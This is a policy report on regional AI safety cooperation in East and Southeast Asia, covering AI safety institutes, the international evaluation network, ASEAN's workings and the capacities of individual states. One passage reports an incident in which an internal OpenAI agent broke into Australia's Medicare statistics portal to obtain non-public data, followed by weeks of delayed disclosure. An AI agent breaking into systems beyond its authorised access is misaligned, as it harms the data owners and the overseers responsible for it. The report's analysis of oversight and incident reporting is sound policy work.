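# Regional cooperation on AI safety in East and Southeast Asia

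## What regional AI safety cooperation means and which bodies already exist

Regional cooperation on AI safety means neighbouring governments working together to find and reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. In East and Southeast Asia, this work is new. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven states, has set up an AI safety network and plans a secretariat for it in Kuala Lumpur. Singapore and Japan jointly test AI models with partner institutes abroad. In July 2026, 29 states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a China-led body in Shanghai.

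### AI safety and the institutes that work on it

AI safety concerns harms ranging from fraud and cyberattack to the loss of human control over advanced models. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington research institute, divides the field into technical and process work. Technical work examines why a model makes the decisions it does, whether it stays reliable under adverse conditions, and whether it produces the results its designers intended. Process work covers how companies build, test, monitor and document what they release. CSIS limits the term "AI safety" to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, but notes that others extend it to weaker systems, and some to bias and ethics.

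The wider usage suits a regional discussion better. One ministry may use "AI safety" to describe its concern about AI-written scams and another its concern about losing control of a frontier model, and a joint programme has to cover both.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, in which staff give a model a set of tasks to see, for example, how much it could help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, help develop standards, and connect governments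 with industry.

An institute of this type has no regulatory powers, so it needs a company's consent to test a model and cannot order the company to hold back a release. In 2024, the director of the American institute told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. An institute in Seoul or Singapore probably has less bargaining power, since most of these companies are based elsewhere. Araujo and colleagues also report that some analysts think such institutes in general specialise too narrowly, while others think they duplicate existing standards bodies or work too closely with the industry they examine.

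### The international network of institutes

The institutes have had a common forum since 2024. On 21 May of that year, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" but makes no firmer commitment. Its list of possible joint activities opens with "may include", and several items are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

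The network's membership had changed by the time it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become members, and Kenya joined without having signed. According to CSIS, the US secretaries of commerce and state announced the final list that September. The mission statement, reproduced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists four priorities, starting with research and testing.

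In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", and the stated purpose is narrower than the one agreed in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this purpose as advancing the science of AI evaluation, which it links to public trust and AI adoption.

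The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan, Singapore and South Korea are the only ones from East and Southeast Asia. China, Taiwan and the other ten ASEAN states are not members. The day after the leaders' statement, ministers from two of those ten states, Indonesia and the Philippines, joined a broader declaration, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

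### Four kinds of joint work

The activities that the Seoul statement lists fall into four groups, and they ask quite different things of a government.

Sharing information is the broadest form of cooperation. The statement mentions the capabilities, limitations and risks of particular models, and the monitoring of harms and safety incidents. Other governments can learn from an incident report what went wrong, with which system, and how somebody noticed. Even close partners withhold some information. In a post that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about how evaluators test. But it would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, along with methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Such material would help an attacker, and a developer could train a model on the test questions.

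In joint testing, institutes from several countries run agreed tests on the same models and compare results. Comparing results is harder than running the tests, because two institutes can give a model the same questions and get different scores if they use different settings for generating answers or different marking rules. They may also put unequal effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Unless these choices match, evaluators may learn nothing about the model from a gap between its scores. Singapore's institute has also pointed out that people seldom use a bare model, so evaluators need ways to test the whole system, including its tools, in a realistic setting.

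Agreeing on standards means settling definitions and procedures that others can then adopt. The network completed its first guide to good practice around the time of its Seoul meeting in July 2026. The guide is written for governments and third-party evaluators, and covers how to define the aim of an evaluation, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and record what happened. CSIS argues that common standards would help companies, because proving a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive. Governments that measure safety in the same way can still set different limits.

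Training officials is the simplest of the four. The Seoul statement refers to the "mutual strengthening of research, testing, and guidance capacities", which in practice could mean courses, staff exchanges or shared software. Training requires little disclosure, and states without an institute have the most to gain from it.

### Why a region might act together

Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes these companies as controlling critical infrastructure and setting de facto standards for everyone else. Patents are a crude measure of this concentration, but China holds 69.7% of AI-related patents and the United States 14.2%. A government in Hanoi or Manila therefore has to manage risks from systems it did not build and whose developers it has little influence over. There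 are four arguments, some stronger than others, for doing this with neighbours rather than dealing with Washington, Beijing and the companies alone.

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how AI can cause harm across borders. Australia lies outside East and Southeast Asia, but it is a member of the network and has its own institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from correspondence tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The damage was slight, as the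 site held only aggregated figures, with no patient histories or bank details, according to the defence minister, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The delay in reporting was more serious. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to the Australian authorities until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach happened. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue* reports that OpenAI alerted "dozens" of institutions around the world to possible improper contact by its agents.

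A regional arrangement might have let Australia warn its neighbours, so that they could check their own systems for the same behaviour. It would not have told Australia any sooner, because the delays occurred inside the company and then inside one agency. Australia's response has so far been national. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, and to open models for evaluation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that it plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". A large, rich market can make such demands alone, but companies may take smaller states' reporting rules more seriously if those states adopt a shared one.

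Crime makes the same consideration more important. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes a wave of cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026, in which criminals used commercial AI models to find and exploit weak points. Japanese companies had reported over 600 incidents by early October, more than in all of 2025. One attack on a cloud provider cut off services for 495 corporate and municipal clients. The experts the newspaper interviewed infer AI's role from the speed and pattern of the attacks, so nobody can say how many would have happened without it. Hackers often operate from abroad, and neither Japan's nor South Korea's new laws appear adequate to deal with them.

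Language is the second consideration. Okolo and Raji argue that leading models are trained on data that includes little from the languages and cultures of much of the world. If so, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in Thai or Burmese, and a developer that tests mainly in English would not notice. This is an inference from the training data, and the joint tests led by Singapore and Japan set out to check it directly. Countries in the region can contribute native speakers who know what harmful content looks like in their own societies, which American and Chinese developers may lack.

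Third, cooperation can pool expertise. Few people specialise in evaluation, and budgets have been modest. Araujo and colleagues report that the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024. CSIS expects institutes that divide the work to save time and money by avoiding duplicate research, but warns that collaboration also takes staff time, which is hardest on the smallest teams. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) therefore advise the network to favour urgent topics that match the institutes' skills and benefit from collaboration. Regional projects could reasonably be chosen by the same criteria.

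The last reason for regional cooperation is to gain more influence abroad. Okolo and Raji observe that frameworks such as the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, are gaining acceptance without the participation of most of the countries they affect. They count ASEAN among the regional bodies that have begun to write their own frameworks. Greater influence matters mainly to Southeast Asian states other than Singapore. It matters less to Japan, which led the G7's work on AI governance in 2023, and to South Korea and Singapore, which already belong to the international network. This is one reason the region's governments may want different things from the same project.

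### How ASEAN and the wider forums work

ASEAN has eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus. In practice, members do not vote, and a proposal goes forward unless a government objects strongly enough to stop it. The resulting texts tend to be voluntary and broadly worded, because the most reluctant member must be able to accept them. When consensus fails, the matter goes to the leaders' summit under the charter, but the summit also works by consensus. For economic commitments, members can agree to let a few countries join later.

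The charter also bars members from interfering in one another's internal affairs. Members can therefore cooperate on AI safety training or voluntary guides without difficulty, but a regional body with the right to inspect a member's AI systems, or to compel it to report an incident, would break with long-standing practice.

The ASEAN chair changes every year, in principle by the alphabetical order of the members' English names. Malaysia held it in 2025, and the Philippines took it in 2026 after the leaders agreed to pass over Myanmar. The chair hosts the summits and chooses what to promote, so a project that one government has pushed hard can lose momentum under the next. Outside states take part as dialogue partners, which have formal standing relations with ASEAN. These include Japan, South Korea, China, the United States and Australia. They meet ASEAN ministers regularly and pay for many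 joint projects, but they have no say in ASEAN's own decisions.

Three wider forums bring ASEAN members together with larger powers. ASEAN Plus Three links the bloc with China, Japan and South Korea, and grew out of the 1997 Asian financial crisis. The East Asia Summit is a yearly meeting of leaders from the ASEAN states, Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 member economies, including China, the United States and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei), and works through non-binding commitments.

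Each of these bodies already has a fixed membership, so choosing a body also means choosing who takes part. ASEAN Plus Three includes China but not Taiwan or the United States, while the international network includes the United States but not China. Governments that want to build something larger therefore have to decide which states belong, whether China is one of them, and which body should house the work, and each decision affects the others.

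## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan as partners

A state is a natural partner in regional AI safety work if it has technical capacity, political will and freedom to cooperate. Technical capacity depends on whether the state has a body that can test advanced models, how many people work there, and what tests or tools they have published. Political will shows in laws, budgets and stated aims. Budgets are usually a better guide than stated aims, since a state can sign a declaration without committing to much. Freedom to cooperate depends on alliances, disputes with neighbours and diplomatic status.

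A government can build technical capacity within a few years by hiring, and a serious incident can change its priorities in weeks, but alliances and diplomatic status change much more slowly. A state with a small institute may therefore be a better long-term partner than one with a strong institute that few governments will work with publicly.

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan are the first candidates because all four are wealthy and already have public bodies that test AI systems. North Korea and Mongolia are not candidates at this stage, because UN sanctions severely restrict scientific cooperation with North Korea, and Mongolia has no safety institute and only a small AI industry.

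### Japan

Japan set up its AI safety institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. The institute's overview of its own work (J-AISI, 2026) lists five technical organisations and 12 participating ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry and the police. A secretariat inside a government IT agency runs the institute day to day. The institute advises the government, collects what Japanese companies and universities know about AI safety, and works with institutes abroad.

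Most of the institute's published work is practical guidance, including guides to evaluating AI systems, responding to incidents, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a summary of its activities in fiscal 2025, describes a software tool and dataset for running the tests in these guides, both free for anyone to use. Japan also leads the international network's work on joint testing.

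All this comes from a very small organisation. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office put its staff at 31, some of whom also hold posts elsewhere, and its supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 at 380 million yen. The same slides list more than 200 staff for the British institute and an initial budget of £100 million, or about 20 billion yen. The budgets may cover different periods, so the ratio of roughly fifty to one is only a rough guide. The Japanese institute's director is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

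Critics say that Japan's base for safety research is thin, and the government largely agrees. In January 2026 the economy ministry (METI) wrote in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* that weak staffing and funding had left the country's AI Safety Institute without sufficient safety and security functions. A draft policy of December 2025 proposed doubling the staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. According to *Post Election Japan*, a law-firm briefing on JD Supra, the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has gone further and spoken of about 200 staff, which would match the British institute. Hiring that many people will take time and would not by itself produce a research base, because studying how frontier models fail takes different skills from writing guides for companies.

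On 29 October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic, a leading American AI developer that makes the Claude models. The Cabinet Office lists three main areas of cooperation: sharing information about evaluation, developing tests and tools, and exchanging views on where the technology is heading. The list does not include early access to unreleased models. Takaichi received Anthropic's chief executive the same day, thanked him for the cooperation on safety and said she hoped for more investment in Japan.

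Japanese policy treats safety as a means to growth. The AI promotion law, enacted in May 2025, is mainly meant to encourage the use of AI. It lets the government investigate providers and give them guidance, but it contains no penalties. The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan under this law on 23 December 2025, with the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

The Japanese government worries that the country has fallen behind in AI. In *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a presentation to a meeting of the safety institute, a Cabinet Office official cited a survey in which 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, against 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Private investment in AI in Japan was $0.93 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth of the American figure. The government wants to raise usage to 50% and eventually to 80%, according to Digital Watch's *Japan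 plans large scale investment to boost AI capability*. The article also reports criticism that the measures in the government's plan lack detail and do not deal clearly enough with misuse.

Spending follows the same priorities. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025) reported plans to set aside 1,239 billion yen in fiscal 2026 for domestic AI and semiconductors. This is more than 3,000 times the supplementary sum for the safety institute, though the figures are for different years and chip factories cost far more than evaluators. The institute also serves the growth agenda. *JAI-Trust*, a set of slides by its director, 村上 (2026), gives its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, because people will use AI more if they trust it. This approach works well as long as testing makes products more reliable, but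 it helps less when a test result would delay a product that another ministry wants on the market.

Japan has begun to give security more weight in its AI policy. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) came only about half a year after the first, because AI agents had developed so quickly. It keeps the growth targets and adds a goal of "AI sovereignty", by which the government means avoiding heavy dependence on any one country or company. But the government also promises to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, to collect and share information about incidents internationally, and to keep the AI law under review.

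On 27 November 2026, after the autumn's wave of cyberattacks, a government panel outlined a bill to amend that law. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the bill would strengthen the state's powers, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Parliament has not yet received it. If it passes in this form, Japan will have moved from encouragement to enforcement in under two years, mainly because of cybersecurity.

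Japan also has its own diplomatic instrument, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in 2023 as G7 chair to work out international rules for generative AI. By that December the G7 had agreed on a framework that included a code of conduct for developers. A Friends Group, open to supportive countries outside the G7, followed in May 2024, and several ASEAN states belong to it. In 2025 companies began publishing reports under the process on how they manage risks. J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) counts 19 participating companies as of May 2025. The whole process is voluntary. Its main attraction for a regional project is that the texts already exist. The July plan names ASEAN as a partner in extending this work.

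Japan is an American ally, a dialogue partner of ASEAN and a member of the international network, so it can work openly with most of the region. Its dispute with China is the main constraint. Japan is also reluctant to commit early. At a meeting on AI security hosted by France in 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi called international cooperation indispensable and said that Japan would hold an AI summit as soon as possible. Japan then declined to sign the closing document, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, because the government did not want to prejudge the approach at this stage. Japan will probably join technical work readily but hesitate over binding texts.

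### South Korea

South Korea announced plans for an AI safety institute around the time it hosted the AI Seoul Summit, and the institute opened in November 2024. Like its Japanese counterpart, it started small. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory, so its staff can draw on engineers who already work on AI and networks.

In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams of Korean companies and researchers to compete to build national foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. The institute evaluates the competing models for performance and safety every six months. Its staff can therefore follow models through development and compare successive versions, which outside testers can rarely do with American systems. But the same government pays for the models, judges them and wants them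 to succeed, so a poor safety result would embarrass the institute's sponsors.

South Korea has gone further than Japan or Taiwan in legislation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Suppliers of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care or lending, must manage the risks and provide for human oversight. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The act does not apply to AI used solely for defence or national security.

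The penalties in South Korea's law are light. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large developer, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year, until at least January 2027, before it imposes any. An opinion piece in Taiwan News calls the act the only binding framework among the Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean laws, but adds that its drafters were clearly careful not to burden domestic industry. Nobody can judge how strictly officials will apply the act until the grace period ends.

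The act could be useful to neighbouring countries even though its fines are small. Large foreign AI companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there. A company then knows whom to contact to report an incident, and officials know whom to ask for answers. In the Medicare case, such a representative might have prevented the delay on the Australian side, but not the longer delay inside OpenAI.

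South Korea mainly wants AI to strengthen its industry. The government aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and Taiwan News puts its investment plan for chip manufacturing and AI at $576 billion. South Korean companies are also leading producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need in large quantities. They sell more of it when American and Chinese companies build data centres faster. Seoul therefore has little economic reason to support measures that would slow the building of larger models, though it can support testing and incident reporting without giving up much. Security concerns give it some reason to accept a slowdown, especially since the autumn cyberattacks also hit South Korean organisations.

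South Korea can work with most of the region. It is a US ally, a dialogue partner of ASEAN, and a member of both the international network and ASEAN Plus Three. But China is its largest trading partner, and Samsung and SK Hynix both have chip factories there. These ties seem to have mattered in "Chip 4", a 2022 proposal for the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to coordinate their semiconductor supply chains. Taiwan News reports that it has produced little policy coordination, and blames political tensions among the members and pressure from China. Seoul would probably be similarly cautious about a safety body that Beijing saw as hostile.

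South Korea and Japan have disputes over the colonial period, and they quarrelled in 2019 over Japanese export controls on chip materials, but their technical cooperation is growing. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the two countries' AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The Korean side presented its research on safety policy and its methods for red teaming models that handle both images and text. The workshop was a modest start, given that both institutes had existed for nearly two years.

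### Singapore

In 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already did research on trustworthy technology, as the country's AI safety institute. The institute therefore has ready access to academic researchers, while the government's digital agency handles policy and much of the work with companies.

Singapore's main technical contribution is a set of testing tools. AI Verify, which the country's digital agency released in 2022, combines software tests with a checklist of how a company manages its AI. It was designed for conventional AI systems, such as those that classify images or score loan applications. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, is for large language models and applications built on them. Testers use it to run benchmark questions and then try prompts designed to get round their safeguards. Both tools are open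 source, so governments and companies elsewhere in the region can use them without buying a licence. In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testers, to learn what testing an application involves in practice.

These tools suit the region well because most of its governments and companies use AI built by others. They are less suited to assessing the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Testing whether a model could plan a serious cyberattack requires specialist knowledge, secure facilities and often the help of the developer, which for Singapore means a foreign company.

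Singapore wants people and businesses to use AI widely. Conventus Law, reporting on the 2026 budget debates, describes a National AI Impact Programme meant to speed up adoption while building in safeguards. Singapore's government is less interested in technological independence than Japan's or South Korea's. In June 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued that most countries could not realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and should concentrate on governing it well and choosing their own partners. Singapore does fund SEA-LION, an open-source language model trained on Southeast Asian languages, which users have downloaded more than 200,000 times.

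This approach makes testing easy to support, since companies buy AI more readily if somebody independent has checked it. Binding rules are harder to support, because Singapore competes to attract technology companies and a strict domestic law could reduce investment. It relies mainly on voluntary frameworks at home but has been bolder in proposing global rules, where any burden would fall on its competitors too.

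The clearest example is Singapore's Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan's speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He asked states to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. In a framework convention, such as the one on climate change, states first agree on principles and institutions and negotiate detailed obligations later. Balakrishnan also suggested that a new international institution might be necessary, and compared it with the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies how states use nuclear material.

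He named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, the use of AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and widespread economic and political disruption. He called for rigorous tests before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene. He did not ask for a halt to development because he thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

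The suggested first steps are more modest than the convention. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan acknowledged that states do not trust one another and proposed starting with scientific cooperation, even where they disagree about rules. They could develop a shared understanding of the risks, make their tests comparable, and report serious incidents quickly across borders. The institutes in the international network already do similar work, and the proposal would extend it to states outside the network. The convention is still only an idea, and "explore all options" commits Singapore to very little. But in the same week Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding government oversight of frontier models.

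The proposal fits Singapore's long effort to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. American naval ships use its bases, but the two countries have no mutual defence treaty, and China is its largest trading partner. Singapore holds official talks on digital policy with the United States and China, and researchers from both contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on safety research priorities. Balakrishnan has also explained Beijing's position more sympathetically in public than most American allies in the region would. The day before his UN speech, he told an audience in New York that China had missed an earlier industrial revolution, suffered for it, and had no intention of missing this one, though he added that he was "projecting" China's motives.

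Singapore is thus the freest of the four to bring rivals together. It can host talks and supply tools, but it is too small to make the United States or China share anything, and it would be in difficulty if either told it to choose between them.

Singapore will also chair ASEAN in 2027. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports the plans Teo set out for that year. The main priority is to help small businesses, workers and governments use AI. Singapore also wants data to move more easily across borders and intends to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together. It will invest in shared resources, including language models, training programmes and governance toolkits, which could give members without an institute a way to start testing.

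Safety is not the main focus of this programme. But Teo was speaking in June, before the UN proposal and the summer's incidents involving AI agents, so safety may have become a higher priority since. Singapore has one year to set the agenda, and anything it starts will need either a permanent institution to run it or the next chair's support.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has more technical capacity than its absence from the international network would suggest. Its digital ministry opened an AI Product and System Evaluation Center at the end of 2023, before Japan had an AI safety institute. The centre tests language models and other AI products for qualities such as accuracy, fairness and security. It does much of the work of an AI safety institute but focuses more on commercial products than on the extreme risks of frontier models. Because Taiwan is outside the network, the centre does not take part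 when members agree on test methods or compare results.

Taiwan's largest company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors, including those that Nvidia designs. This makes Taiwan very important to the AI industry but gives it little direct influence over safety. A chip manufacturer does not know what models its customers' customers will train, and making processors does not give it expertise in evaluating models. Taiwan's role would become much larger if governments agreed to monitor computing power or build security features into chips, since they could hardly do either without its cooperation.

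Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, promulgated in January 2026, sets out principles for government policy, including safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. It assigns responsibility to the National Science and Technology Council and requires ministries to review their own rules. Taiwan News notes that it imposes few hard legal obligations. Its effect will depend largely on what the ministries write under it, so for now the act mainly shows what the government intends.

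The Taiwanese government's ambitions for AI are largely industrial. President Lai Ching-te has launched ten major AI infrastructure projects to make Taiwan an "AI island". Taiwan's economy gains from every new data centre that needs its chips, so the government has the same reason as South Korea's not to want AI development to slow.

Security matters more to Taiwan than to most governments, because China claims the island and has not ruled out force. In 2025 Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, over concerns about data security. It has also funded a language model in traditional Chinese characters, the script used in Taiwan, partly to give users an alternative to models shaped by censorship on the mainland. Studying how models handle Chinese-language propaganda and fraud would serve both AI safety and Taiwan's national priorities, and its neighbours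 could learn from the results. But work that treats Chinese models mainly as a threat would be hard to combine with a project that includes China.

Taiwan News describes a collective action problem. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each want to become the leading AI power after the United States and China, so each has a reason to keep its rules light to avoid losing investment to the others. If all three adopted basic safeguards together, none would be at a disadvantage. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that companies choose locations largely by how strict the AI rules are, and the article offers no evidence that they do. Subsidies, electricity and skilled workers may well matter more. South Korea also passed its AI law without waiting for the other two.

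Taiwan's main difficulty is its diplomatic status. Only about a dozen states recognise it, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore do not. Balakrishnan recommends the United Nations for its universal membership, but Taiwan is not a member, so it would have no seat in negotiations on the convention that Singapore proposes. It also does not belong to ASEAN's forums, though it takes part in APEC.

Governments that want to work with Taiwan use less formal routes. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have representative offices in Taipei that do much of the work of embassies. The Global Cooperation and Training Framework, which Taiwan and the United States began in 2015 and Japan later joined, runs workshops for officials and experts on subjects such as cybersecurity. Taiwan's computer emergency response teams already exchange warnings with counterparts across the Asia-Pacific. The proposal in Taiwan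 News for a dialogue with Japan and South Korea would also use semi-official channels, because a formal intergovernmental body would invite coercion from Beijing.

Taiwan could share test questions, research and warnings about incidents through such channels, but it would struggle to join anything that requires a treaty, a ministerial signature or a national seat. Its partners also have to decide how much Chinese displeasure they will accept for holding a workshop with Taiwan, and their decisions may change from year to year.

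### How the four compare

Singapore does well on all three tests, though it is small. Japan and South Korea have more money and larger research communities, but their institutes have yet to benefit much from either. Taiwan's limits are almost entirely diplomatic, so more staff or a stronger law would do little to remove them.

| Partner | Technical capacity | Political will | Freedom to cooperate |
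|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Medium: useful guides and a leading role in joint testing, but only 31 staff in the Cabinet Office's count | Medium and rising: growth comes first, but the government is preparing penalties and plans a larger institute | High with US partners and ASEAN; low with China during the current dispute |
| South Korea | Medium: a young institute with regular access to Korean models | Medium: a binding law, but small fines and a grace period until at least January 2027 | High with US partners and ASEAN; cautious about anything aimed at China |
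| Singapore | Medium to high: open-source testing tools and a university-based institute, but less suited to the most dangerous capabilities | High abroad, with its UN proposal; mostly voluntary rules at home | High: works with the United States, China and ASEAN, but depends on the goodwill of both powers |
| Taiwan | Medium: an evaluation centre and a central place in chip supply, but no part in the network's tests | Medium: a law of principles with few obligations, and strong security concerns | Low: mostly semi-official channels, and APEC as Chinese Taipei |

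## The other Southeast Asian states as partners

The other ten ASEAN states have done less work on AI safety. Most have focused on general digital policy rather than on testing advanced models. They differ greatly in their capacity, will and freedom to cooperate. Vietnam already has a binding AI law, while Timor-Leste is still building basic infrastructure.

Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) compared all eleven countries of the region in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit group. They drew on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025, and on their own research into policies up to June 2025. The roundtables had more than 1,000 participants and over 30 panellists, including officials, company staff and academics. Every country had a representative.

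They place Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Thailand in a more mature group. Each had a national AI strategy and had adopted a broad voluntary framework or was close to doing so. The other five had not yet published a strategy. All eleven governments wanted AI for economic growth, and many borrowed their rules from the European Union, UNESCO or ASEAN. The eleven also had similar problems, including poor data, weak cybersecurity, small budgets and too few specialists.

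This classification relies on policy documents, which a government can write without being able to test a model. It is also more than a year old, and since then Vietnam has passed a law and Malaysia has announced a safety institute.

### Malaysia

In July 2026 Malaysia launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a company under the digital ministry, to replace the National AI Office as the government's central AI body. Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* reports that the government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute on the same day. The institute's tasks include safety assessments, red teaming, standards and training. AI Malaysia Berhad also takes on the role of a national AI security institute, so the two bodies will have to agree on how to divide their responsibilities.

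Malaysia has no binding AI law yet. Its September 2024 guidelines set no specific legal duties, according to Báo Mới's *Quốc gia Đông Nam Á ra đạo luật riêng đầu tiên* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies* reports that the government held a public consultation on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026 and plans to introduce it in parliament in early 2027.

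The bill may go further on advanced AI than most of the region's drafts. Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wants testing, monitoring and human oversight in place before highly capable or autonomous systems are used more widely. He was answering a question about international calls to slow AI development. According to El Balad, he replied that technology should develop alongside the ability to control its risks, which stops short of endorsing a slowdown.

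Malaysia hopes that AI will help it become a high-income country, and it has had a boom in data-centre construction. Its plan for 2026–2030 contains 28 initiatives, half for particular sectors and half for needs such as talent, computing infrastructure and finance. Some politicians want more than construction, and in February 2026 a member of parliament warned that Malaysia must not become merely a consumer market for AI, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia’s AI governance Bill still taking shape* (2026).

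Malaysia has no defence treaty with the United States or China and trades heavily with both. As ASEAN chair in 2025, it sponsored ASEAN AI Safe. Its main weakness is technical capacity, because the institute is only months old and has not yet built a record of testing.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, is the first comprehensive one in force in Southeast Asia, as Le (2026) notes in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*. The Ministry of Science and Technology is in charge of it. Providers must classify each system as high, medium or low risk before they deploy it, and high-risk systems must let people oversee them and intervene. Vietnam News Agency's *AI Law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* lists five criteria for high risk, including how far a system runs without human control. By July the government had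 named 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ’high-risk’ AI systems* (2026).

The law exempts AI used only for defence, security or cryptography, as Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law* explains. Le also reports complaints that the law was rushed and vague. Officials drafted it in three months, and an industry group representing OpenAI and Microsoft said companies had too little time to comment. Two lawyers told her that the broad prohibitions give local authorities extensive enforcement powers. For example, the law bans spreading forged material that threatens national security or public order.

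Because of these prohibitions, Vietnam and its partners would have to agree on whether political criticism counts as harmful before they exchange test questions about harmful content. They could avoid the problem by starting with fraud or cyberattacks, where definitions differ less.

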